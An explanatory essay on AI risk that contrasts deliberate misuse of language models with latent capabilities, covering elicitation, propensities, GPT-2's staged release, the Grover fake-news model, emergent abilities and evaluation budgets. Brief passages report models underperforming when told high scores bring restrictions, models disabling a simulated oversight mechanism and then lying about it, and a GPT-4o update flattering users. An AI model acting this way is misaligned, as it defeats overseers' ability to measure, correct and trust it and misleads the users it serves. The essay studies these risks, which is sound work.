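# Misuse of language models and risks from their own latent capabilities

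## Who intended the harm, and who knew the model could do it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models, as are AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Harm from a model can start with a person who misuses it, such as a propagandist who has it write fake news. Fear of this led the developer OpenAI to withhold its GPT-2 model in 2019. Harm can also start with an ability or tendency of the model that its developers had not discovered. Both are called AI risk, but the first depends on what the user intended and the second on what the developers knew.

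### How a text predictor comes to have abilities nobody listed

Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that word slightly more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

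Training tends to build whatever skills improve the predictions, including arithmetic and translation, which are not specified anywhere in that procedure. A program that can add can more easily continue a page that reads "417 + 286 =", and the ability to translate helps with a page where a French paragraph is followed by its English version. The developer picks the text and the scoring rule, and the abilities come as a by-product. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes such systems as "grown", in contrast to normal software, which people program.

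A second stage, post-training, turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that rated highly. Post-training can add skills, and it also changes which skills the model displays.

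Nobody can yet reliably determine a finished model's abilities from its weights. Models learn their own strategies for solving problems, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the company does not understand how its models do most of what they do. So people mostly discover a model's abilities by trying it on different tasks. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) concludes that even after training, a model's creators may be unaware of most of its capabilities.

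A latent capability is something a model can do that nobody has yet drawn out of it or measured. Working out where someone took a photograph is a likely past example. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models that accept pictures as well as text. Models of this kind had developed the ability without training aimed at it. The researchers removed the location data that cameras attach to files and asked the models to guess where each picture was taken. On pictures resembling social media posts, the most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, came within one kilometre 61% of the time. Most of those pictures contained writing, which must have helped. On street-view scenes from around the world, the same model came within 100 kilometres only 11.6% of the time. The example shows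 that models can develop an ability without being trained for it, but Grainge and colleagues did not investigate what the developers knew beforehand, so it does not show how long the ability went unnoticed.

Elicitation is the work of bringing out the most a model can do, through prompting, further training or tools. For example, a tester might give a model a web browser and try twenty differently worded requests to see whether any of them gets a street name out of it. Nordby (2025) points out in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* that one success proves the ability exists, while a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt. Some models have also scored lower than usual when experimenters told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

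If a model can do something only after training on thousands of examples of it, it is unclear whether the ability was latent or the tester taught it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for distinguishing teaching from elicitation. This distinction matters for assigning blame. A developer can fairly be held responsible for an ability that a clever prompt uncovers, but it is much less clear that the developer is responsible for one that somebody else trained into the model.

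### Harm that a person intends

Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. A fraudster who has a chatbot write messages in the style of a bank is misusing it. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, also require intention, so they exclude accidents and incompetence. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, include the condition about the developer's wishes, which narrows the term. If a government builds its own surveillance model and uses it to persecute a minority, Anderljung and Hazell count that as misuse, but the narrower definition excludes it because the government is the developer.

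Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive, such as an invented report that a polling station has closed. A voter who believes the report and forwards it to friends spreads misinformation, which is false information shared without intent to deceive, though the text may be identical. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shape what an audience thinks or talks about. For example, one office might run two hundred fake accounts that all praise the same minister without saying anything false about the minister.

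How much to blame the model in such cases depends on its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what the same person could do without it. If a chatbot tells a would-be poisoner only what he could have found on the first page of a web search, the marginal risk is close to zero. The definition is hard to apply because someone has to choose what "without it" means. Studies of weapons and hacking usually compare a model with internet search. A developer could instead compare its new model with those already on the market, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises against relying on that comparison alone, because the baseline changes with each release. If each new model raises some risk by 5% over the one before, the risk after twenty releases is more than two and a half times its original level, though no single comparison showed an increase of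 more than 5%.

### Two questions, four answers

Misuse means that a user intended harm, while a latent capability is an ability that people didn't know the model had. A case can involve either, both or neither, because whether someone meant harm is independent of whether the developer knew the model could do it. The examples below are invented, but the abilities in them are real.

| | The developer knows of the ability | The developer does not know of the ability |
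|---|---|---|
| **A person intends harm** | A fraudster has a chatbot write an e-mail that seems to come from the victim's bank. | A stalker uploads a stranger's holiday photo and gets the name of the street, before anyone at the company has tested for this. |
| **Nobody intends harm** | A tenant asks for a letter to the landlord, and the draft cites a law that does not exist. | A user asks for a caption for a picture of her new house, before anyone has run that test, and the caption she posts gives away the address. |

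The stalker and the proud homeowner use the same ability, and their cases differ only in that the stalker intends harm. The fraudster also intends harm, but that case differs from the stalker's in whether the developer knew the model had the ability being used.

What a developer knows about a model's abilities changes over time, so the classification of a case can change too. After researchers published figures on how well models locate photographs, no developer could claim to be unaware of the ability. By October 2026, *Not Where You Think* (2026) was treating location-guessing by models that reason in steps and search the web as an established privacy threat that needed defenses. An ability can also be known to some people and not others. Users may discuss it widely for months before the company measures it, or a research team inside the company may be studying it while the people who approve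 releases have no test for it.

### When the ability is familiar and the behaviour is a surprise

The tenant's letter is a difficult case for the grid because everyone knows that a chatbot can make up a law on request, but here it did so when nobody had asked. A propensity is how readily a model does something it can do, whether or not anyone asks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, lists the two separately as sources of risk, with hacking skill among the capabilities, and discriminatory bias and a tendency to "hallucinate", or fabricate, among the propensities.

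*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can have all the skill it needs and still do harm, using the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system could find the best allocation, but it favours one gender or age group, so the results are unfair, and making it better at scheduling would not fix this.

The same paper expresses the difference mathematically. The usual model of capability, borrowed from the theory of examinations, gives the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty, so more ability always raises the chance of success. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues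 multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. The chance of success is then high when θ is between l and u and falls on either side of that range.

One illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the middle one is best. Someone too willing to take risks picks the chance of $500, and someone too cautious picks the $10. If the upper limit u goes to infinity, the second curve becomes a constant 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability, so a capability is mathematically a propensity that one cannot have too much of.

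Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then used prompts to push models from six families towards one extreme or the other of a propensity. Propensities estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone. This is good evidence that propensities can be measured, but weaker evidence about those that nobody induced, which are the worrying ones. The instruments are also still rough. For the battery of 28 propensities that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026, one language model wrote each test question with an intended band on a seven-step scale, and another rated the questions without seeing the intended bands. The two models' bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one step at both ends for 83.2%.

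A well-documented surprise of this kind came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Flattery was a known capability, and the company had been discussing the risk for some time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and this and other changes probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but automated tests looked good and a trial group of users liked it, and the company released it.

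The trouble in this episode came from ordinary users making ordinary requests, but the tests that could have blocked the release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the company's tests before deployment tracked sycophancy, the technical name for this sort of flattery.

Misalignment, a narrower idea than propensity, means that a model knowingly acts against its developer's intent, with or without a malicious user. "Knowingly" here does not imply that the model is conscious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about having done so. Harm can also occur without a malicious user or a misaligned model. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, and that changing any one actor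 would not have prevented. For example, rival companies might all cut their testing short because each expects the others to.

### Why a safeguard needs somebody to know

Most safeguards against malicious users depend on someone having described what those users want. A content filter needs categories to block, refusal training needs examples of what to refuse, and staff who ban abusive accounts have to recognise abuse. Until someone has thought of using a model to locate strangers from their photographs, these safeguards can't catch a stalker who tries it, because the request looks like a tourist's question about a place.

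Under the Google DeepMind procedure that Shah and colleagues describe, a developer tests a model for the ability to cause severe harm and adds safeguards against misuse only if the tests find it. The developer commits in advance to add safeguards at a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, such as being able to walk a novice through making a nerve agent. Testing first makes some sense because safeguards get in the way of legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. But the procedure depends on the tests finding the dangerous abilities, and Anderljung and Hazell warn against expecting such searches to be complete, because the uses of these models are hard to foresee.

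A few safeguards work even if the developer didn't know in advance what the model could do. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use and withdraw it. OpenAI did this with the flattering update, starting the rollback within four days of the launch and completing it in about 24 hours. Withdrawal limits harm only after it has started, and it isn't possible for developers who publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Knowing about a capability is also not enough to prevent its misuse. Every developer knows that its chatbot can write a convincing e-mail from a bank, so further testing for that ability wouldn't protect the fraudster's victims, who need barriers to the fraud itself.

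The seven cases below, from 2019 to 2026, were chosen because they differ in who intended harm and in how much the developer knew about what the model could do, so they are not a representative sample.

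## GPT-2 in 2019, withheld for fear of fake news

In the mid-2010s, much of the discussion of AI safety concerned machines that might pursue goals nobody had intended. The AI researcher Ian Goodfellow objected to this emphasis in a 2016 answer on Quora. He thought the most important issue was malicious use by people, because people's goals conflict and different people will build and control AI. Even a perfectly obedient system can do harm if the person giving the orders wants to hurt someone. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, found no use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" earlier than Goodfellow's.

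Two years later 26 authors, three of them at OpenAI, published a long report on the subject, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They left out accidents, and also races between rival developers, which fall under structural risk. The political threats they listed included surveillance, targeted propaganda and manipulated video. They also asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing a finding or withhold it, and left the question open.

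### The announcement

OpenAI was by then developing GPT-2. A senior employee, whom Shevlane interviewed under a pseudonym, remembered colleagues wondering whether they had made "deep fakes for text" and advising against a release before the November 2018 US midterms. Around the turn of the year, the same employee generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit in an airport and was alarmed at how good the output had become. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post that described generating long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a similar system. OpenAI's staff wanted to raise the dangers before others shaped the discussion.

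OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story, adding an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical ones. It also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

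OpenAI listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. It added that there might be others it could not yet anticipate. It published a much smaller version of the model and withheld the full one, the training data, and the training code.

In May OpenAI began calling this approach staged release, in which a developer publishes a family of models gradually, from smallest to largest. According to the company's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the purpose was to allow time between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model on 5 November. The first announcement gave slightly lower parameter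 counts for the three smaller models. Before the May release OpenAI considered, among other things, how easily people could generate coherent text with each size, how soon others would replicate it, what uses had been found so far, and how much demand there was for good uses.

### Why the decision was about writing and nothing else

The February announcement also reported that GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise, translate and show some reading comprehension without training on those tasks. Its scores were far below those of specialised systems, but OpenAI expected them to rise with more data and computing power. Some of these abilities have obvious harmful uses. For example, a government could use summarisation and translation to monitor its citizens' messages. However, OpenAI explained its decision to withhold the model entirely by the text GPT-2 could write.

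The debate over GPT-2 centred on fake news, and surveillance dropped out of it. Shevlane explains this by what he calls the identification problem. A laboratory that wants to slow the spread of an ability has to identify something that is both risky and not already widely available, since withholding what everyone has achieves nothing. In 2019 researchers already had BERT, a Google model from the year before. GPT-2 wrote much better than BERT, but it was at most slightly better at sorting, searching or summarising text. Withholding it would therefore have made no identifiable difference to anyone planning automated surveillance.

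That is a sensible way to decide about one model, but the baseline moves with each release. A series of models can therefore make surveillance much cheaper even if each step is too small to count as new. Shevlane thinks AI research is especially prone to this because its publication system rewards small, frequent advances.

### Would anyone believe it?

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, working as OpenAI's research partners, tested the fear about fake news by showing people articles and asking whether they were credible. OpenAI reported in August that in one group 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had generated the samples and chosen which to show, as a disinformation operation would. The 72% is therefore a result for a human and a model working together. This is a fair proxy for a propagandist, who would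 also discard nonsensical articles, but it overstates what GPT-2 could do unattended.

In a later Cornell survey, text from the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 on a ten-point credibility scale, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small gain at the last step made it more inclined to release the full model. The size of the gain depended heavily on the baseline. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the version published in August, but 0.84 points higher than the one published in May, a difference OpenAI itself called significant. Neither comparison measures the marginal risk, which depends on how well the same propagandist would have done writing by hand. Readers may also find an article credible without changing their minds or votes because of it.

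Other partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained GPT-2 further on the writing of white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists, and got models that produced propaganda for each ideology. So judging the model as published was not enough to establish what others could turn it into. By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no strong evidence that anyone had done so, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

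### Grover, a model built to write fake news

In late May 2019 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published a model made for the very purpose that OpenAI feared. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, reasoned that a defender should first build what the attacker would build. GPT-2 was awkward for a propagandist because it wandered. An ordinary language model treats a text as one string of words x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, with

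p(x) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

so the only way to steer it is to write the opening oneself. Their model, Grover, instead learned the joint probability of five parts of a news article: the website, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. In training, the researchers randomly divided each article's parts into two groups, and Grover learned to produce one group from the other. A user could then supply a headline linking vaccines to autism, a date and the address of a respectable newspaper, and get the article. Grover could go on to invent the byline and write a better headline.

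Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated 100 articles of each kind, three workers to an article. They rated real news above Grover's imitations of it, but they found Grover's rewrites of articles from known propaganda sites more trustworthy than the originals, with average scores of 2.42 and 2.19 out of 3. The workers were judging whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so this is mostly a finding about style. It is perhaps less surprising than it sounds, given that Grover had learned to write from 120 gigabytes of professional journalism.

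Grover could also be adapted to detect its own output. After seeing 5,000 Grover articles and a supply of real ones, the detector told the two apart with 92% accuracy. The best rival detector reached 73%, and guessing would give 50%. Some of that lead came from the detector's size. When Zellers and colleagues used a mid-sized Grover to detect the largest one's output, accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 70.1% for a GPT-2 detector of the same size.

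The detector works because of how such models choose words. To avoid nonsense, a generator usually picks only from the most likely words, for example those that together make up 96% of the probability. Human writers sometimes use a word from the remaining 4%. The chance that a human text of n words never does so is about 0.96ⁿ, which is under 2% for 100 words and less than one in 500 million for 500 words. A text with no unlikely words is therefore suspicious, and the model that generated it is best able to detect the cut-off. If an attacker removes the cut-off, the text drifts further from human writing the longer it runs, which also makes it detectable. Detection was hardest with a cut-off between roughly 94% and 98%.

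Zellers and colleagues concluded from this that developers should release generators, since keeping them private would leave defenders with little recourse. One of their experiments also supports OpenAI's staged release. A detector given only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover did no better than guessing, but adding text from the mid-sized model raised its accuracy to about 78%. Publishing a smaller model can thus help people prepare for a larger one, which is one purpose of staged release.

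A detector that is 92% accurate can still be wrong about most of the articles it flags. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 articles, of which machines wrote 1,000, and the detector correctly classifies 92% of each kind. It catches 920 of the machine-written articles but also flags 7,920 written by people, so about nine out of ten flagged articles are human-written. OpenAI estimated that a usable system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Its own detector, released in November, caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low for the detector to be used alone.

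### How long the delay lasted

OpenAI had said from the beginning that others could reproduce GPT-2, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Zellers and colleagues put the cost of training their largest Grover model, which was the same size as the full GPT-2, at $25,000, plus $10,000 to collect the data. They withheld that version from the public at first, but they published the training code and sent the model to researchers who asked by e-mail. According to Shevlane, they vetted these researchers mostly by looking them up on Google.

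In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used about $43,000 of free computing from Google, but his model turned out to be much weaker than the original. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a replica that was roughly as good as the original, the first that anyone could download. They had used $500,000 of free computing from Google, most of it on variants that did worse than their first attempt, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model that let users choose the style of the text, including that of a conspiracy-theory forum.

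Google stood to benefit commercially from its generosity. According to Gokaslan, code for models of this kind ran most easily on Google's chips at the time, and each published replication served as advertising for them. Its competitor NVIDIA responded by releasing code for training an 8.3-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA hardware, but did not release the trained model.

Shevlane calls staged release a partial success and estimates that it delayed a malicious user's access to a model like the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months. The delay came partly from cost and partly from companies that chose to cooperate. The language model developers Hugging Face and AI21 Labs said they would release nothing larger than OpenAI had, although AI21 thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated.

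### The argument over the decision

Many researchers thought withholding the model was futile. One assistant professor at New York University told the press that a single person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. A comparable model took longer than that to become public, but a delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare. In April 2019, two months into the delay, a member of OpenAI's policy team warned a colleague that they were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions about release.

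Outside researchers said they could have helped develop defences, but OpenAI gave the larger models to only four partner institutions before the public release. Rowan Zellers, lead author of the Grover paper, told Shevlane that not releasing was the biggest danger, because defenders would have no answer when an adversary built something better. An OpenAI employee replied that AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how someone might use such a model to topple a government in East Africa, so the company was talking to disinformation specialists about that. Another academic doubted that wide access would help defenders, and compared the idea to thinking that giving everyone early access to nuclear technology would have produced great defences against nuclear weapons.

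I find neither reply quite adequate to a practical point that Shevlane makes, which is that the restriction helped to defeat itself.

Zellers and colleagues sought access to GPT-2 and built their own model when OpenAI offered only a restricted version. The Brown students also wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey, proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it after an unflattering finding.

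A third complaint was that OpenAI was calling GPT-2 dangerous to advertise it. One researcher joked on Twitter that the model had beaten the previous record on a standard test of word prediction by 0.8 points and so was "dangerous now". The figure was right. The score had fallen from 18.3 to 17.48, and lower is better. But the test averages over single words, so it is a poor guide to whether a model can keep a story going for a page, which is what had changed. Shevlane observes that a laboratory can hardly call its work dangerous without implying that it is a breakthrough, so competitors for scientific credit were bound to take the warning as a boast. OpenAI's staff conceded to him that the decision to withhold the model was partly symbolic.

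Supporters of withholding GPT-2 defended the decision mainly for its symbolism. They thought the model itself was fairly harmless but wanted the field to practise caution before it built something worse. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, had talked Leahy through the possible misuses without fully convincing him. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, told him that the direct harm would probably be small but that the precedent mattered. Leahy immediately changed his mind and decided not to release his model.

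This practice has drawbacks. Leahy told Shevlane that the air of mystery around GPT-2 had made copying it more attractive. The practice also worked better at companies, where managers can stop a publication, than at universities, which mostly have no such power over their researchers. Google, Microsoft and Facebook each went on to withhold some models because of risk. A release schedule also doesn't help if the model leaks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

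### What the rule could catch

In effect, OpenAI named a feared use, published a smaller model, watched for that use, and then decided whether to release the next size. It said in August that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plans for the full model. If spammers had started using that version in the autumn, OpenAI could have noticed and withheld the full model, although the Brown students' copy was already online by then.

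The staged release could not reveal uses that only become practical at full size, because nobody can observe them in a smaller model. This mattered little for the credibility of the generated text, since the scores rose gradually with model size, but GPT-3 and its successors would show abilities that smaller models lacked. Nine months with little sign of misuse was also weak evidence about later years, when propagandists did start using chatbots. Once the full weights were public, OpenAI could not act on anything new it learned.

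In February, OpenAI had given biased language, which can do harm without a malicious user, as one of its reasons for caution. By November it had tested GPT-2 for some gender, racial and religious biases. It published a description of the problems alongside the model and did not delay the release because of them.

The focus on one feared use also shaped what researchers studied. OpenAI's four partner institutions examined whether readers believed GPT-2's text, whether extremists could use the model, what biases it had, and whether software could detect its text. All four projects were about text the model wrote, not what someone could do by having it read text.

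## GPT-3 and later models, whose abilities were found after training

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Users could give it a new task by few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples into the input, followed by an unsolved one. The model continues the pattern without further training. The largest version could usually add three-digit numbers after being shown a few solved sums, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. The smaller versions mostly could not, and nobody had a full list of what else the largest one could do.

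### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Before training a model, developers can predict quite accurately how well it will guess text. They measure this by the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is 0.69, and at 0.95 it falls to 0.05. When a developer scales up the model, the training data and the computing power together, the loss falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase cuts it by roughly the same percentage. Ganguli and colleagues report that the power law holds over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations.

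Some abilities improve almost as steadily. Ganguli and colleagues had language models predict people's film ratings, from one to five stars, given each viewer's age, gender, occupation and earlier ratings. The typical error fell from 1.06 stars with the smallest model to 0.94 with the largest. Predicting the average rating every time gave an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system had an error of 0.82. By extending the trend, they estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, so a company could decide against such a project without training anything.

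Their central claim, though, is that a predictable loss does not make particular abilities predictable, and addition is their clearest example. Every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit sums right. The 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%. All the versions of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion version scored 60%.

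Anyone extrapolating from the small models' addition scores would have predicted that the large model couldn't add. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. The loss is an average over all the training text, and three-digit addition is such a small part of that text that the ability can change greatly while the loss barely changes.

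### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper lists dozens of examples, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The size at which an ability appeared varied between models. GPT-3 began to do arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a Google model, at 68 billion.

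Even a model's builders can misjudge what later models will be able to do. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different design. Google later beat chance by increasing scale alone, with PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters.

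A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p to the power L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens:

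| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 77% |

As a model improves, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply, even though nothing sudden has happened inside the model. A short test makes the rise look more sudden, because a model that gets 0.2% of answers right will usually score zero on a hundred questions, and a researcher may conclude that it lacks the ability.

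The same arithmetic makes the rise in GPT-3's addition scores look less abrupt. If every sum had three digits and the errors were independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean the models got each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. The errors are not really independent, since a forgotten carry makes the next digit wrong, but the smaller models had probably learned something about addition that their scores did not show.

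Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the edits needed to correct each answer, instead of marking it right or wrong, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, involved just two ways of scoring, exact match and multiple choice. They then produced apparent emergence in models that reconstruct images, by counting an image as a success only if its error fell below a cut-off.

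Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss was improving in small models whose scores were still flat. But they thought scoring could at most partly explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a label. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. A model gets no credit until the right option becomes its most probable one, so a small change in probability can raise its score on a question from zero to one. When they rescored LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, its jumps disappeared.

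Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used the Brier score too, along with the probability of the right answer, on the 57-subject exam and a Chinese counterpart. Scores still improved sharply once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, which is evidence against the idea that a smoother measure always gives a smoother curve. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance details of training. They then tested the models on sums of lengths that were not in the training data. The models fell into distinct groups of better and worse performers, even with a continuous measure. If chance details decide whether an ability appears, nobody can predict it exactly from scale.

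So scoring explains many of the famous examples, but probably not all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves said explicitly that large models might still have emergent abilities.

### Why a smooth curve can still surprise people

Even where the scoring explanation is right, the practical problem remains, because people often care about the thresholds that smooth measures remove. An attacker's program with one wrong line may not run at all, in which case being 95% correct doesn't help the attacker. Shah and colleagues make this objection and add that the choice of a smooth measure may depend on hindsight, because researchers looked for one only after they had seen the jump.

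A second problem, which I think is more serious for safety, is that researchers can extrapolate performance only on tasks that someone has already measured, whichever score they use.

OpenAI could in principle have seen some progress in GPT-2's addition by measuring its errors digit by digit, but it could not have tracked an ability that nobody had thought to test. Such an ability might improve smoothly from one model to the next and still come as a surprise when a user first tries it. Writers on AI policy call this the "unexpected capabilities problem" and use it to argue for regulation.

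Forecasts of the abilities people measure have improved, but they remain much weaker than forecasts of the loss. Developers routinely use small models to decide how to train large ones. According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), this isn't always reliable, partly because scores on some tests rise above chance only in models trained with a lot of computing power. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes predictions for particular tasks as substantially noisier and less reliable than the scaling laws for loss.

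*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews some ways to get around this problem. One is to sample a small model's answers so many times that rare successes become measurable. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero on a hundred questions, but 100,000 attempts should give about ten successes, which is enough to start plotting a curve. Another is to train small models further on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size, and use the shift to estimate when it would appear without the extra training. Both methods need a task chosen in advance and a way to check the answers.

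### Better ways to use a finished model

Scale can give a model unexpected abilities, but people can also discover new abilities months after a model's release by finding better ways to use it, without changing its weights.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before answering, is an example. Wei and colleagues report that it beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only in models of about 100 billion parameters, so a researcher who tried it on a small model would reasonably have given up on it. Similarly, training on tasks phrased as instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only much larger ones, although another group soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. The effect of an elicitation method on one model is therefore a poor predictor of its effect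 on the next.

The abilities a test finds also depend on how much computing the tester allows. Recent models can work on a problem for a long time, running programs, checking results and starting again, but many tests stop them early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how much ability this hides. The study gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger token budgets than usual. When a model ran short of room in its context window, it summarised its earlier work and carried on, and it could submit up to 999 answers to a problem.

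The benefit of a larger token budget depended heavily on the subject. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. This figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Scores on two software tests rose only 0.3 and 1.3 points, but those tests already allowed large budgets. Scores on a medical test barely changed.

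The hacking results are the most worrying for misuse. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier tests of ten models on 71 hacking exercises, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit, so the tests understated what each could do. Newer models also tended to make better use of large token budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may underrate each generation by more than the last. A company that has tied its safeguards to a capability threshold may therefore not notice when a model crosses it.

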